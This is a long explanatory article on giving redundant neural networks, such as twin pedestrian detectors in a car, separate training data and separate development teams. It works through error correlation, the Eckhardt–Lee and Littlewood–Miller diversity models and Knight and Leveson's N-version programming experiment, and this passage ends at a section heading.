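# Separate training data and separate development teams for redundant neural networks

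## What does it mean to give redundant networks their own data and their own developers?

In engineering, redundancy is the use of several components for the same task, so that the system still works when one fails. Nuclear plants have long relied on it to shut reactors down. Some systems built on neural networks now use it too, running two or more networks in parallel on the same scene in the hope that one catches what another misses. Each network, together with the processing around it, is called a channel. The term is standard in reactor protection. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a channel as the whole chain of hardware and software that turns one sensor signal into one protective signal.

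A car might have a forward camera and two networks, A and B, that both search every camera image for pedestrians. The car brakes if either network reports one, so it stops if A misses a pedestrian but B detects her, and drives on only if both miss her.

Suppose now that B is an exact copy of A. The copy protects against a broken chip, but if A fails to detect a pedestrian, B fails too, because it computes the same answer from the same image. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, checked this by giving a trained classifier of handwritten digits the same image 10,000 times. The output was identical every time. To catch such errors, the two networks have to differ, and the developers have to decide how.

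N-version programming, a software technique that *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces to Chen and Avizienis, uses separate teams to write the same program from one requirements document. The versions run in parallel, and a vote decides the output. The hope is that different people will make different mistakes. A neural network, however, takes most of its behaviour from its training examples. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) point out in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that engineers commonly treat the labelled data as the specification of a vision component and the network as its implementation. Two teams that train on the same images therefore work from the same specification, including its mistakes, which is the reason for separating the data as well as the developers.

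### When both networks miss the same pedestrian

A joint failure occurs when all the redundant channels are wrong on the same input. Some joint failures are coincidences, as when A misses a pedestrian because of one quirk and B misses her because of an unrelated one. Others have a single cause, and engineers call these common-cause failures. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines them as failures of several items that result from a single cause and would otherwise be considered independent. It adds that the potential for them makes redundancy less effective.

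For A and B, the single cause could be a shared dataset that contains no wheelchair users, or a labelling guideline (the written rules that tell annotators what to mark and how) under which annotators skip anyone more than half hidden behind a parked van. It could also be a hard input, such as a person in dark clothes on a wet road at night, which can make both networks fail even if they share no training images. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that engineers can often remove the common causes of plain hardware and software faults by technical means. It adds that when a component works as built but is not good enough for the situation, they can often minimise the common factors, for instance by using different kinds of sensor, but not eliminate them entirely. A missed pedestrian is usually this second kind of failure.

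How strongly two channels fail together is a quantity that one can measure. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, use the Pearson correlation between the two failure events, which goes by the name of error correlation and the symbol ρ. Write down, for every input, a 1 if A is wrong and a 0 if it is right, and do the same for B. The error correlation is the ordinary correlation between these two columns: their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If both networks have the same failure rate p, each column has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)), and the covariance is the joint failure rate minus p². Rearranging gives

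joint failure rate = ρp(1−p) + p²

The p² is what coincidence alone would produce. Everything else comes from correlation. Let each network miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, so p = 0.001:

| Error correlation ρ | Both networks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds like next to nothing, and it makes joint failures a hundred times more frequent than independence would. The reason is easier to see after dividing the formula by p. Given that A has missed a pedestrian, the probability that B misses her too is ρ(1−p) + p, or about 0.101 in this case. For rare errors and equal failure rates, then, ρ is very nearly the share of one network's errors that the other repeats. If B repeats one in ten of A's misses, the second network can improve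 on the first by a factor of ten and no more, however small p is. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that ρ has to be about as small as p itself before two channels behave like independent ones, and they remark that correlations even as low as 0.01 are rare in nature. (A value that low would also cut the amount of test driving a developer needs, which is much of the reason people want it.)

Real networks can have error correlations far down the table. Doran and Reif trained two digit classifiers that differed in numerical precision on the same 60,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others. One was wrong on 42 images and the other on 39. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to coincide on less than one image. The two networks gave the same wrong digit on 24, which puts ρ at about 0.59 or a little higher by the formula for unequal rates. These were small networks on an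 easy task and they shared all their training data, so the figure is only a baseline without separation.

ρ is hard to interpret when the channels differ in quality. Suppose A misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and B misses 1 in 100, including every pedestrian that A misses. B is then useless as a backup, but ρ is only about 0.31 because B also makes many errors that A doesn't. ρ also applies only to a particular pair of trained networks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had classified correctly before. If that network had been A, and B had failed on those same sessions, retraining would have improved A but created new joint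 failures.

### From one pool of images to two companies

Developers can separate A and B to different degrees. The table lists these from weakest to strongest, and each row includes the separations in the rows above it.

| Degree of separation | What A and B stop sharing | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random disjoint split of one pool | Individual training images, and labelling slips on them | Places, cameras and dates of collection; labelling guideline and annotators; developers; task definition; pretrained model; public datasets; test set; the world |
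| Separately collected data | The collection campaign and its gaps | Labelling guideline and annotators; developers; task definition; pretrained model; public datasets; test set; the world |
| Separate labelling process | Labelling guideline, annotators, labelling tools | Developers; task definition; pretrained model; public datasets; test set; the world |
| Separate team | Network design, training code, daily decisions | Management; task definition; often the pretrained model, public datasets and test set; the world |
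| Separate organisation | Management, in-house tools, in-house test set | The customer's task definition and acceptance tests; public datasets and pretrained models that anyone can download; the world |

A random disjoint split divides one pool of examples at random, so that no example trains both networks. In one experiment, Doran and Reif split 60,000 images into two sets of 30,000. The method is easy, but it does little to prevent the networks from sharing errors. If the pool has no images of wheelchair users, neither half has any, and if the annotators followed a bad rule, they followed it in both halves. The split does prevent a single bad image, such as a mislabelled pedestrian, from misleading both networks.

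Separate collection goes further, since two fleets of cars that record on different roads are less likely to miss the same things. (A developer can also deliberately divide an existing pool by place, weather or time of day; this designed split lies somewhere between the top two rows.) But the images still go to the same annotators with the same guideline, and if the guideline leaves out people on electric scooters, both networks learn to treat them as background. A separate labelling process adds a second guideline and second annotators. If a trained model produces the labels instead of people (auto-labelling), the process also needs a second model, because two networks that learn from the same auto-labeller can both learn to miss what it misses.

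A separate team makes its own choices of network design and training method, and design choices matter. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran pairs of object detectors on images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n and the related YOLOv5n were both wrong on about 16% of objects, counting false detections as objects. YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different design, were both wrong on about 8%. FCOS was also more accurate than YOLOv8n, so some of that gain may come from its accuracy alone. Separate teams still work on the same task, though. If the requirements say "pedestrian" and never mention a person pushing a bicycle, two teams may well leave out that case for the same reason. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* lists similar causes of shared errors among programmers. A similar education, a common language or the same reference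 material leads people to the same misreading, and gaps in the specification affect every version.

The two teams may also start their training from the same pretrained model, a network already trained on a large general collection of images. This is likely if both teams work in one company. A shared test set can hide errors, though it doesn't cause them. If it contains no children in costume, both teams can ship a network that fails on them, and neither will notice.

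For reactor protection systems, Preckshot ranks a different company as the most effective human separation, followed by a different management team in the same company, different designers and programmers, and different testers. Management ranks so high because it controls the resources and culture in which engineers work. He also warns that a different supplier is weak evidence of different hardware, because many computer designs use the same chips and, in the extreme case, two suppliers relabel the same manufacturer's circuit board. A fair modern equivalent is two companies downloading the same pretrained model.

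The ladder is a simplification, because a company can hire two separate teams and still give them the same dataset. Bloomfield and colleagues also use "organisational diversity" to mean having a separate team test the network. That may find errors the builders overlooked, but it doesn't add a second network. However separate A and B are, "the world" stays in the last column, because both cameras see the same wet road.

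### Which joint errors matter

Which errors matter depends on how the car combines the two outputs. So far we have assumed that the car brakes if either network reports a pedestrian, a rule Cheng and colleagues call a Boolean OR. Under this rule the car misses a pedestrian only if both networks do, and the formula above gives the rate of these joint misses. However, the car also brakes when either network raises a false alarm. If each network reports a phantom pedestrian in 1 empty image in 10,000, the car brakes unnecessarily in almost 2 in 10,000. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* that the automotive standard ISO 21448 classes unintended emergency braking as hazardous behaviour, since the car behind may not stop in time.

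Under the opposite rule, the car brakes only if both networks report a pedestrian. A phantom has to appear in both to trigger braking, so joint false alarms are the ones to worry about. But a miss by either network is enough for the car to hit someone, so the miss rate rises to nearly 2 in 1,000. Correlation between the misses helps here, and with ρ = 1 the rate would fall back to 1 in 1,000.

Majority voting needs at least three channels, and with three it fails when two are wrong together. If three independent networks each have an error probability of p = 0.001, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 1,000,000. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the majority is wrong between 1 and 3 times in 10,000, depending on how often all three fail at once. Majority voting does not work with only two networks. Nagao and Machida test a "consensus" rule that keeps any detection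 reported by at least half of the detectors, which for two detectors is the same as the OR rule.

Disagreement can also be an output. Doran and Reif accept an answer when their two classifiers agree and otherwise return "undecided". For the pair described above, accepted wrong answers fell from roughly 0.4% of images to 0.24%, while 0.30% became undecided. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the system can do with an undecided image; a car, for example, can slow down. On the remaining 0.24%, both classifiers give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs cannot reveal the error.

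The same limit holds for any voting rule. Nagao and Machida tested five detectors of different design on the simulator images. On average, at least one detector was right on 95.6% of objects, and all five were right on 62.8%. The accuracy of any voting rule falls between those figures, because voting can't correct the 4.4% that all five got wrong. For the pedestrian, where a miss is worse than a needless stop, the OR rule is the natural choice, and the aim is then to reduce how often all the networks miss.

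Separate data and separate developers are meant to make redundant networks more independent, and anyone considering them needs to know how much independence they add and what their drawbacks are. The degree of independence matters in practice because the automotive standard ISO 26262, as summarised in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, lets designers spread a safety requirement over redundant elements only if these are "sufficiently independent". The drawback is that the individual networks can get worse. Each trains on fewer images if the developers split a fixed pool, and a second organisation may be worse at the job. Preckshot warns that hiring one with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee diversity but also many fundamental errors.

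## Why can networks that share no training data still fail together?

Suppose two teams that never talk to each other collect and label their own images and train their own networks, A and B. The networks then have as little in common as two networks for the same task can have, but they still won't necessarily fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in 1985 for separate teams writing the same program, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) sets out the argument step by step. The same algebra applies to networks unchanged.

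### Independent development and hard inputs

The model starts with a development process, which includes everything that determines the final network: how a team collects and labels images, which design it picks, how it trains, and the seed (the random numbers that set the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples). If a team repeated the process from the start, it would get a slightly different network. If it did this thousands of times and gave every network the same input x, the share that failed would be θ(x), the difficulty function. θ might be 0.001 for a pedestrian on an empty pavement at noon and 0.4 for someone in dark clothes on a wet road at night.

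Difficulty depends on the process as well as the scene. If a guideline leaves out people on electric scooters, θ is close to 1 for a scooter rider even in bright sunshine.

Eckhardt and Lee treat A and B as two separate runs of one process, and the rest takes three steps.

1. Fix an input x. Each network fails on it with probability θ(x), and because the runs are separate, A's result carries no information about B's. Both fail with probability θ(x)².
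2. A car does not meet one fixed input. It meets a random one, so average over all the inputs it may meet. One network fails at the rate E[θ], and both fail together at the rate E[θ²].
3. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Therefore

joint failure rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the rate that independent failures would give. The variance of θ is never negative and is zero only if θ is the same for every input, so independent development gives independent failures only if all inputs are equally hard. Littlewood and colleagues consider this so unlikely in real problems that one should always expect failures to be positively correlated.

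Suppose θ, the probability that a network fails on a given input, is 0.001 for 95% of inputs and 0.4 for the other 5%. One network then fails on 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 2.1% of inputs. Two networks fail together on 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.4², or 0.80%. If their failures were independent, the joint rate would be 2.1% squared, or 0.044%, about 18 times lower. With p as the failure rate of one network, the error correlation from the previous section is ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1−p)), or about 0.37.

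The failures are dependent because we don't know which input the car has met. We assume that the two networks fail independently on any particular input. But if we know only that A has just failed, the probability that the input is hard rises from 5% to about 95%, and on a hard input B fails 40% of the time. The input is the common cause of the failures, even though nothing passed between the teams.

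This also limits how much ordinary improvement can help the pair. If the teams made their networks perfect on the easy 95%, each network's failure rate would fall from 2.1% to 2.0% and the joint rate would stay at 0.80%. If no input has a difficulty above some maximum θmax, the joint rate is at most θmax × E[θ], so B repeats at most a share θmax of A's errors. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives software assessors a similar bound, which multiplies an upper limit on one program's failure rate by the highest probability that any single fault is present. A second channel is worth much more when only one network in a hundred fails on even the hardest input than when nearly all networks fail on some inputs.

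The results are averages over all the pairs that a process could produce. A particular A and B may do better or worse, and a developer cannot tell which from the model. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could estimate θ for a real software project, because many teams would have to write the same program.

Some images are harder for neural networks than others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the seed. Of these networks, 63.8% misclassified one test image and 39.3% misclassified another. The average network misclassified about 5.6% of the test set, so if all images were equally hard, about 5.6% of the networks would misclassify each one.

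Jordan does not calculate a joint failure rate, but his figures imply one. He uses each image's error rate, θ, to work out how much a network's test score would vary if its errors on different images were independent, and gets a standard deviation of 0.145% over 10,000 images. The average of θ(1−θ) is therefore about 0.021. Subtracting this from the mean of θ, 0.056, leaves 0.035 for the mean of θ². This means that two of these networks both fail on about 3.5% of images, against 0.3% if their failures were independent, and ρ is about 0.6. Jordan calls the errors approximately independent, but he means one network's errors on different images, not two networks' errors on the same image. All 60,000 networks had the same training data, so these numbers combine the effects of hard images and a shared dataset.

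In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem that also applies to networks trained on separate data. They consider all the networks a training process could produce and treat the share that gives each answer as that answer's probability. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images that 70% of the networks label "pedestrian" contain one. If the probabilities are calibrated, two networks from the process disagree on average exactly as often as one network is wrong.

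On a task with two answers, pedestrian or no pedestrian, two networks disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. If each has error rate ε and they fail together at rate J, each is wrong alone at rate ε − J, so they disagree at rate 2(ε − J). By the theorem, this rate equals ε, so J = ε/2, and B repeats half of A's errors however small ε is. Roughly, calibration means that when 70% of such networks answer "pedestrian" on a group of images, about 70% of those images contain one. The images are ambiguous given what the networks can learn, and a second network of the same kind does not make them clearer. The result depends on calibration. Jiang and colleagues found near-calibration on several image benchmarks, including for networks trained on disjoint data, but the networks' error rates were far above 1 in 1,000, and the equality broke down for some kinds of images that differed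 from the training data.

### When A and B come from different processes

Two teams with different habits do not run the same process. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 by giving each process its own difficulty function, θA and θB. On a fixed input both networks fail with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

joint failure rate = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance takes the place of the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for A's process tend to be easy for B's. Keep the earlier numbers, so that each process has θ = 0.4 on 5% of inputs and 0.001 elsewhere, but let the two hard sets overlap by different amounts:

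| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail on | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80% | 18 times higher |
| Half | 0.40% | 9 times higher |
| One in twenty | 0.044% | the same |
| None | 0.004% | 11 times lower |

The top row shows Eckhardt and Lee's result. Independence requires that inputs that are hard for process A are no more likely than other inputs to be hard for process B, which here means an overlap of one in twenty. Using different processes does not guarantee this. If the night-time pedestrian is hard for both processes because the camera records almost nothing, the condition fails.

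Littlewood and colleagues say negative covariance may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity" and see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found one negative covariance, in programs from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but establishing it took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. The correlation was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, where 27 programmers solved the same problem. Network developers can try to make the covariance negative by choosing which conditions each network trains on. Changing only the network design is unlikely to be enough, since *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) found that networks with different architectures still agree on which images they get right.

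Different processes still have an advantage on average. Because 2θAθB is never larger than θA² + θB², a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of a pair built entirely by A's process and a pair built entirely by B's. It may still do worse than the better of those two pairs. Suppose A's process is as above, and B's has θ = 0.5 on the same hard 5% of inputs and 0.2 on all others. The mixed pair then fails together on 1.0% of inputs, compared with 0.80% for two networks from A's process, even though about 88% of B's failures fall on inputs that are easy for A. This example illustrates Preckshot's worry about an inexperienced second supplier. Littlewood and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which two second-rate but very different processes make a better pair than the best process used twice.

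Using different sensors changes the difficulty functions but doesn't guarantee independent failures either. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues discuss a reactor with one protection channel that reads temperature and another that reads pressure. They argue that the channels are unlikely to contain the same faults, but that their failures will probably still correlate because some plant conditions are harder to handle than others, whichever variable a channel reads.

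All these formulas are for the OR rule. With a majority vote among three channels, using different processes does not always help, even on average. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct three processes with the same failure rate for which a trio with one channel from each does worse than a trio from a single process.

### One shared dataset or two halves

Developers with 2n labelled images can train both networks on all of them, using different seeds, or split the images at random and train each network on n. They can compare these choices using the difficulty function. The comparison uses the algebra of a software-testing model from Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004), with datasets in place of test suites. It does not come from a published paper on networks.

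The failure rate θ₂ₙ(x | D) is the share of seeds that produce a network that fails on x after training on a dataset D of size 2n. Averaging it over all the datasets the developers might have collected gives θ₂ₙ(x), the difficulty of x for a process with 2n examples. For some inputs, the failure rate depends heavily on which dataset the developers collected, and V(x), the variance of θ₂ₙ(x | D) over datasets, measures this dependence.

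If both networks train on the same D, only the seeds differ between them, so they fail together on x with probability θ₂ₙ(x | D)². The average of this over datasets is θ₂ₙ(x)² + V(x), by the same rule about variances as before. Averaging over inputs gives

shared data: joint failure rate = E[θ₂ₙ²] + E[V]

If the networks train on disjoint halves, the halves are independent samples of size n, and nothing random is common to the two networks:

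disjoint halves: joint failure rate = E[θₙ²]

The split removes E[V], but it raises the difficulty, since networks that see fewer examples usually fail more. It reduces joint failures only if

E[θₙ²] − E[θ₂ₙ²] < E[V]

Suppose halving the data multiplies the difficulty of every input by the same factor r. The condition then becomes r² < 1 + v, where v is the ratio of E[V] to E[θ₂ₙ²]. In the running example, suppose θ₂ₙ on the hard 5% of inputs is 0.2 for half of the possible datasets and 0.6 for the other half, so that it averages 0.4. V is then 0.04 on those inputs, v is 0.25, and the networks with shared data fail together on 1.0% of inputs instead of 0.80%. The split does better if halving the data raises the hard inputs' difficulty from 0.4 to less than about 0.447, an increase of 12%. If the increase is larger, the split makes the pair worse as well as each network.

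The result of the comparison depends heavily on why the networks fail. In each of three extreme cases, the dataset alone determines whether a network fails on an input, and the chance of failure with 2n examples is assumed to be 1%. If both networks share the data, they fail on the same inputs, so their joint failure rate is also 1%.

| The network fails on the input if its training data contain | One network fails, shared data | Both fail, shared data | One network fails, half the data | Both fail, disjoint halves |
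|---|---|---|---|---|
| no example of that kind | 1% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| fewer than two examples of that kind | 1% | 1% | 16% | 2.4% |
| at least one harmful example, such as a bad label | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |

The top row could describe images of wheelchair users. If a pool of 2n images has a 1% chance of containing none, a random half has a 10% chance. Both halves lack wheelchair users only when the whole pool does, so splitting the pool leaves the joint failure rate unchanged and makes each network ten times as likely to fail. If a network needs two examples before it learns, the split also raises the joint failure rate, because a pool with exactly two wheelchair users may divide so that each half gets one, which is too few for either network. In the bottom row, disjoint data cut the joint failure rate by a factor of about 400, since a harmful example can reach only one network.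 Real networks are less clear-cut, because one bad label seldom decides an output and learning a new kind of object usually takes far more than two examples.

Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence on how big V is. They trained networks of one standard design on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each. Pairs trained on the same images from different starting weights had a test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Pairs trained on disjoint sets of images had a test error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%. Two networks can disagree when both are wrong, so these figures give only a lower bound on how often both fail, which is the error minus half the disagreement. The bound is about 18.4% for shared images and 16.2% for disjoint ones. If failures were independent, both networks would fail on about 11.3% of images, so even networks with no training images in common failed together much more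 often than that.

If networks with disjoint images are wrong in different ways at least as often as networks with the same images, sharing the images adds at most about 2 percentage points to the joint failure rate. Then v is no more than about 0.13 and r is about 1.06, so dividing those 10,000 images would help only if it raised the difficulties by less than roughly 6%. The estimate is crude, and these networks' error rate of one in three is very different from a pedestrian detector's. But most of the overlap in their errors came from test images that were hard for any network of that kind, and only a small part came from the particular training images.

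The comparison changes when computing power, rather than data, limits training. Suppose a fleet records far more data than either network can use, and each can train on only n examples. Both networks can then train on the same n examples, or each can train on a different n. Separate sets remove the variance term without increasing difficulty.

### What counts as a separate example

The formula for disjoint halves assumes that the halves are independent samples, which they are if every example is drawn separately from the same population. But driving data come as sequences of frames, and at ten frames a second, a pedestrian who takes eight seconds to cross the road appears in 80 nearly identical images. If the developers split the frames into two halves at random, each frame in A's half has a 75% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in B's. Both networks then learn from the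 same person in the same coat, and from the same labelling mistake if the annotators repeated it from frame to frame. Although the halves share no images, the networks are trained almost as if they shared one dataset, so most of the variance term remains.

Developers can avoid this by keeping each drive whole and assigning drives at random. That works for events that happen once, like the crossing, but not for fixed objects. If a fleet passes the same bus shelter every morning, an advertising poster there with a life-size photograph of a person will appear in both halves. Assigning whole places at random solves that problem as well. In either case, the n in the formulas is closer to the number of drives or places than to the number of frames. Half a million frames from 40 drives are a small sample of the world, and dividing them leaves each network with 20 drives.

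The formula above requires A and B to be two runs of one process, which is why the assignment must be random. If the developers instead choose which places each network's data comes from, giving A the city centre and B the motorways, the split is designed and the networks have different difficulty functions, so Littlewood and Miller's formula applies.

Training sets drawn independently from the same collection campaign still share its gaps. If the cars recorded only in summer, failures on pedestrians in snow are part of θₙ.

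Two networks can also share random factors other than training data. If both teams start from the same pretrained model, the difficulty of each input depends on which model they picked, and the variance from that choice adds to the joint failure rate exactly as V does. Popov and Littlewood suggest that their formalism fits any kind of commonality between programs. In one of their examples, a team discovers an ambiguity in the specification and the managers clarify it for everybody. A correct clarification makes all the versions better and more alike. If the clarification is wrong, every version fails on the inputs it affects, much as two networks do when their annotators follow the same bad guideline.

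### Testing two programs on the same or separate test suites

The published counterpart of the choice between shared and separate training data concerns the test suites used in debugging. Popov and Littlewood consider two programs written by separate teams, each debugged with a randomly generated test suite. They assume that the testers notice every failure, repair every fault behind it and introduce no new ones. If each program gets its own suite, the programs still fail independently on any fixed input, and Eckhardt and Lee's formula still holds, with the lower difficulties that remain after testing. If both programs get the same suite, the joint failure rate gains an extra term equal to the variance, over possible test suites, of the probability that a tested program fails on the input. For a single input this variance can be as high as 0.25, when half of the possible suites would certainly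 expose the problem and the other half would certainly miss it. When the programs come from different processes, a covariance replaces the variance here too, and it could in principle be negative.

A common suite of the same size is therefore worse for the pair. Popov and Littlewood also consider the case where tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, so the teams can merge their two suites and run all the tests on both programs. Sharing is then better, because under their assumptions testing only ever removes failures, and a program tested on both suites still handles every input it would have handled after one. Merging brings no improvement only if the extra tests find nothing new.

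This guarantee does not transfer to networks. More training data usually lower a network's error rate, but they can also introduce errors, as retraining did in the traffic classifier of Bloomfield and colleagues. The harmful example in the table above is another such case, which perfect repair rules out for programs. So training two networks on the same 2n examples may be better or worse than training each on its own n, and developers have to measure which. They can do so by training pairs both ways over several splits and counting joint failures on one test set that neither arrangement has used.

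Popov and Littlewood also examine back-to-back testing, where testers run both programs on the same inputs and investigate any differences in output. In the worst case, when two programs that fail together always give the same wrong output, this testing makes each program more reliable but not the pair, because it finds only failures that the other program would have covered. Developers who pick new training images from the cases where A and B disagree face the same problem, since an image of a pedestrian whom both networks miss is never selected.

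Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, reaches similar conclusions by counting faults instead of inputs. He assumes a pool of possible faults, where fault i gets into any one program with probability s(i). On average, a program then has Σs(i) faults, and two programs share Σs(i)². The second sum divided by the first, β, is the share of one program's faults that the other also contains, and it corresponds to E[θ²]/E[θ] for inputs.

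Suppose testing leaves a fraction f of each program's faults. If both teams remove faults in the same order, as they would with a shared test suite, a common fault that survives in one program also survives in the other. β then stays about the same, assuming a fault's place in the order doesn't depend on whether it is common to both programs. If each team removes faults at random, a common fault survives in both programs with probability f², so β falls to fβ. With β = 1% and f = 0.1, 1% of the remaining faults are common after shared testing and 0.1% after separate testing.

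Bishop links β to failure rates by assuming that common faults cause failures about as often as other faults and that the remaining faults cause failures independently. The pair then fails together at the rate βp + (1−β)²p², which is nearly the formula from the previous section with β in place of ρ. For small p, adding the second program reduces the failure rate by a factor of at most 1/β. He compares this with data on a large number of programs submitted to a programming contest. As the worst programs were removed step by step, the reduction from pairing first grew and then levelled off at a factor of about 100, which corresponds to a β of about 0.01.

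In Bishop's model, separate testing has no disadvantage, because each team's tests are equally effective whether or not the other team uses them. It does have one when a fixed stock of tests must be divided between the teams. Suppose there are two test suites, each of which misses a random fraction f of the faults. If each program is tested with a different suite, a fault that both programs contain survives in both with probability f². If both programs are tested with both suites, the probability is still f², because the fault must escape both suites. The expected number of common faults is therefore the same, but using both suites leaves only a fraction f² of each program's other faults instead of f. The wheelchair row of the table shows the same effect with missing images instead of missing tests.

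## What happened when separate teams wrote the same program?

Engineers adopted N-version programming early because they expected that separately written versions would rarely fail on the same input. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that each version would need less testing because voting among the versions would catch errors that testing missed. One proposed buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody had properly tested the underlying assumption that versions fail independently, and they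 set out to do so.

### 27 programs and a million inputs

The program decides whether a hypothetical anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. It takes up to 100 radar points and a set of parameters and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the conditions through a matrix of logical rules and returns 241 true-or-false values, one of which is the launch decision.

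Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the whole program alone, in Pascal, from the same specification. Knight and Leveson had rewritten that specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" version that had been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold version's.

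The programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, or about 1%. The average program failed on 702 inputs in a million.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson counted the inputs on which two or more of the 27 programs failed. If program i fails at rate pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is P₀ = (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₂₇). The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum, over all programs, of pᵢP₀/(1−pᵢ). Two or more therefore fail with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the measured failure rates, about 127 such inputs would be expected in a million, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates the same figure. The experiment produced 1,255. The test statistic, z = (1,255 − nP)/√(nP(1−P)) with n = 1,000,000, was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed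 to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

The tenfold excess understates how dependent the pairs were, because an input on which eight programs fail counts once but involves 28 pairs. The published table contains 4,550 joint failures when counted by pair, or about 13 per million inputs for an average pair among the 351 possible. Independent failures would give 0.36 per million, so joint failures were about 36 times more frequent than independence predicts. A pair that fails only when both programs fail was still 54 times more reliable than a single program, compared with about 1,900 times if failures had been independent.

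Whether two programs came from the same university made little difference to how often they failed together. A program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on about 11 inputs per million on average, and two programs from the same university on about 15. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been 0.36 for both kinds of pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them.

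### What the shared mistakes were

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Faults that only one programmer made were often slips. One program passed the wrong array index to a function, which caused 1,297 failures.

The shared faults came from misunderstandings. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 0° and 180°, so two slightly different angles can have cosines that a limited-precision comparison treats as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one program failed because of it on only eight inputs. Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer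 checked only one of these cases. One program failed 231 times for this reason, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

Knight and Leveson blame the shared faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than on the specification. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch one-off slips but miss misconceptions. Shared faults would then make up a larger proportion of the faults left after testing than of the original faults, since a programmer who misunderstands the geometry will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

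Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different errors still caused programs to fail on the same inputs, because some special cases are awkward in several parts of the solution at once. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that the difficulty lies in the input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson concluded that small changes to the working environment would not have prevented many of these joint failures.

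The structure of the program may also have made the dependence worse. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an effect called error masking. Suppose an output is true if any of several conditions is true, and two versions independently compute one condition wrongly with probabilities a and b. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens with probability P₀ for this output. The first version then visibly fails at rate aP₀, the second at rate bP₀, and both together at rate abP₀. That joint rate is 1/P₀ times what independence predicts from the visible failures. If the other conditions are all false on 2% of inputs, the visible failures coincide 50 times as often as independence predicts, although the internal errors are independent. The launch interceptor program has many such OR operations, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst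 case. Similarly, if a car is already braking for a van, a network's failure to detect the pedestrian beside it has no visible effect. The misses that matter come from scenes where nothing else makes the car brake, and those scenes are the same for both networks.

### The dispute

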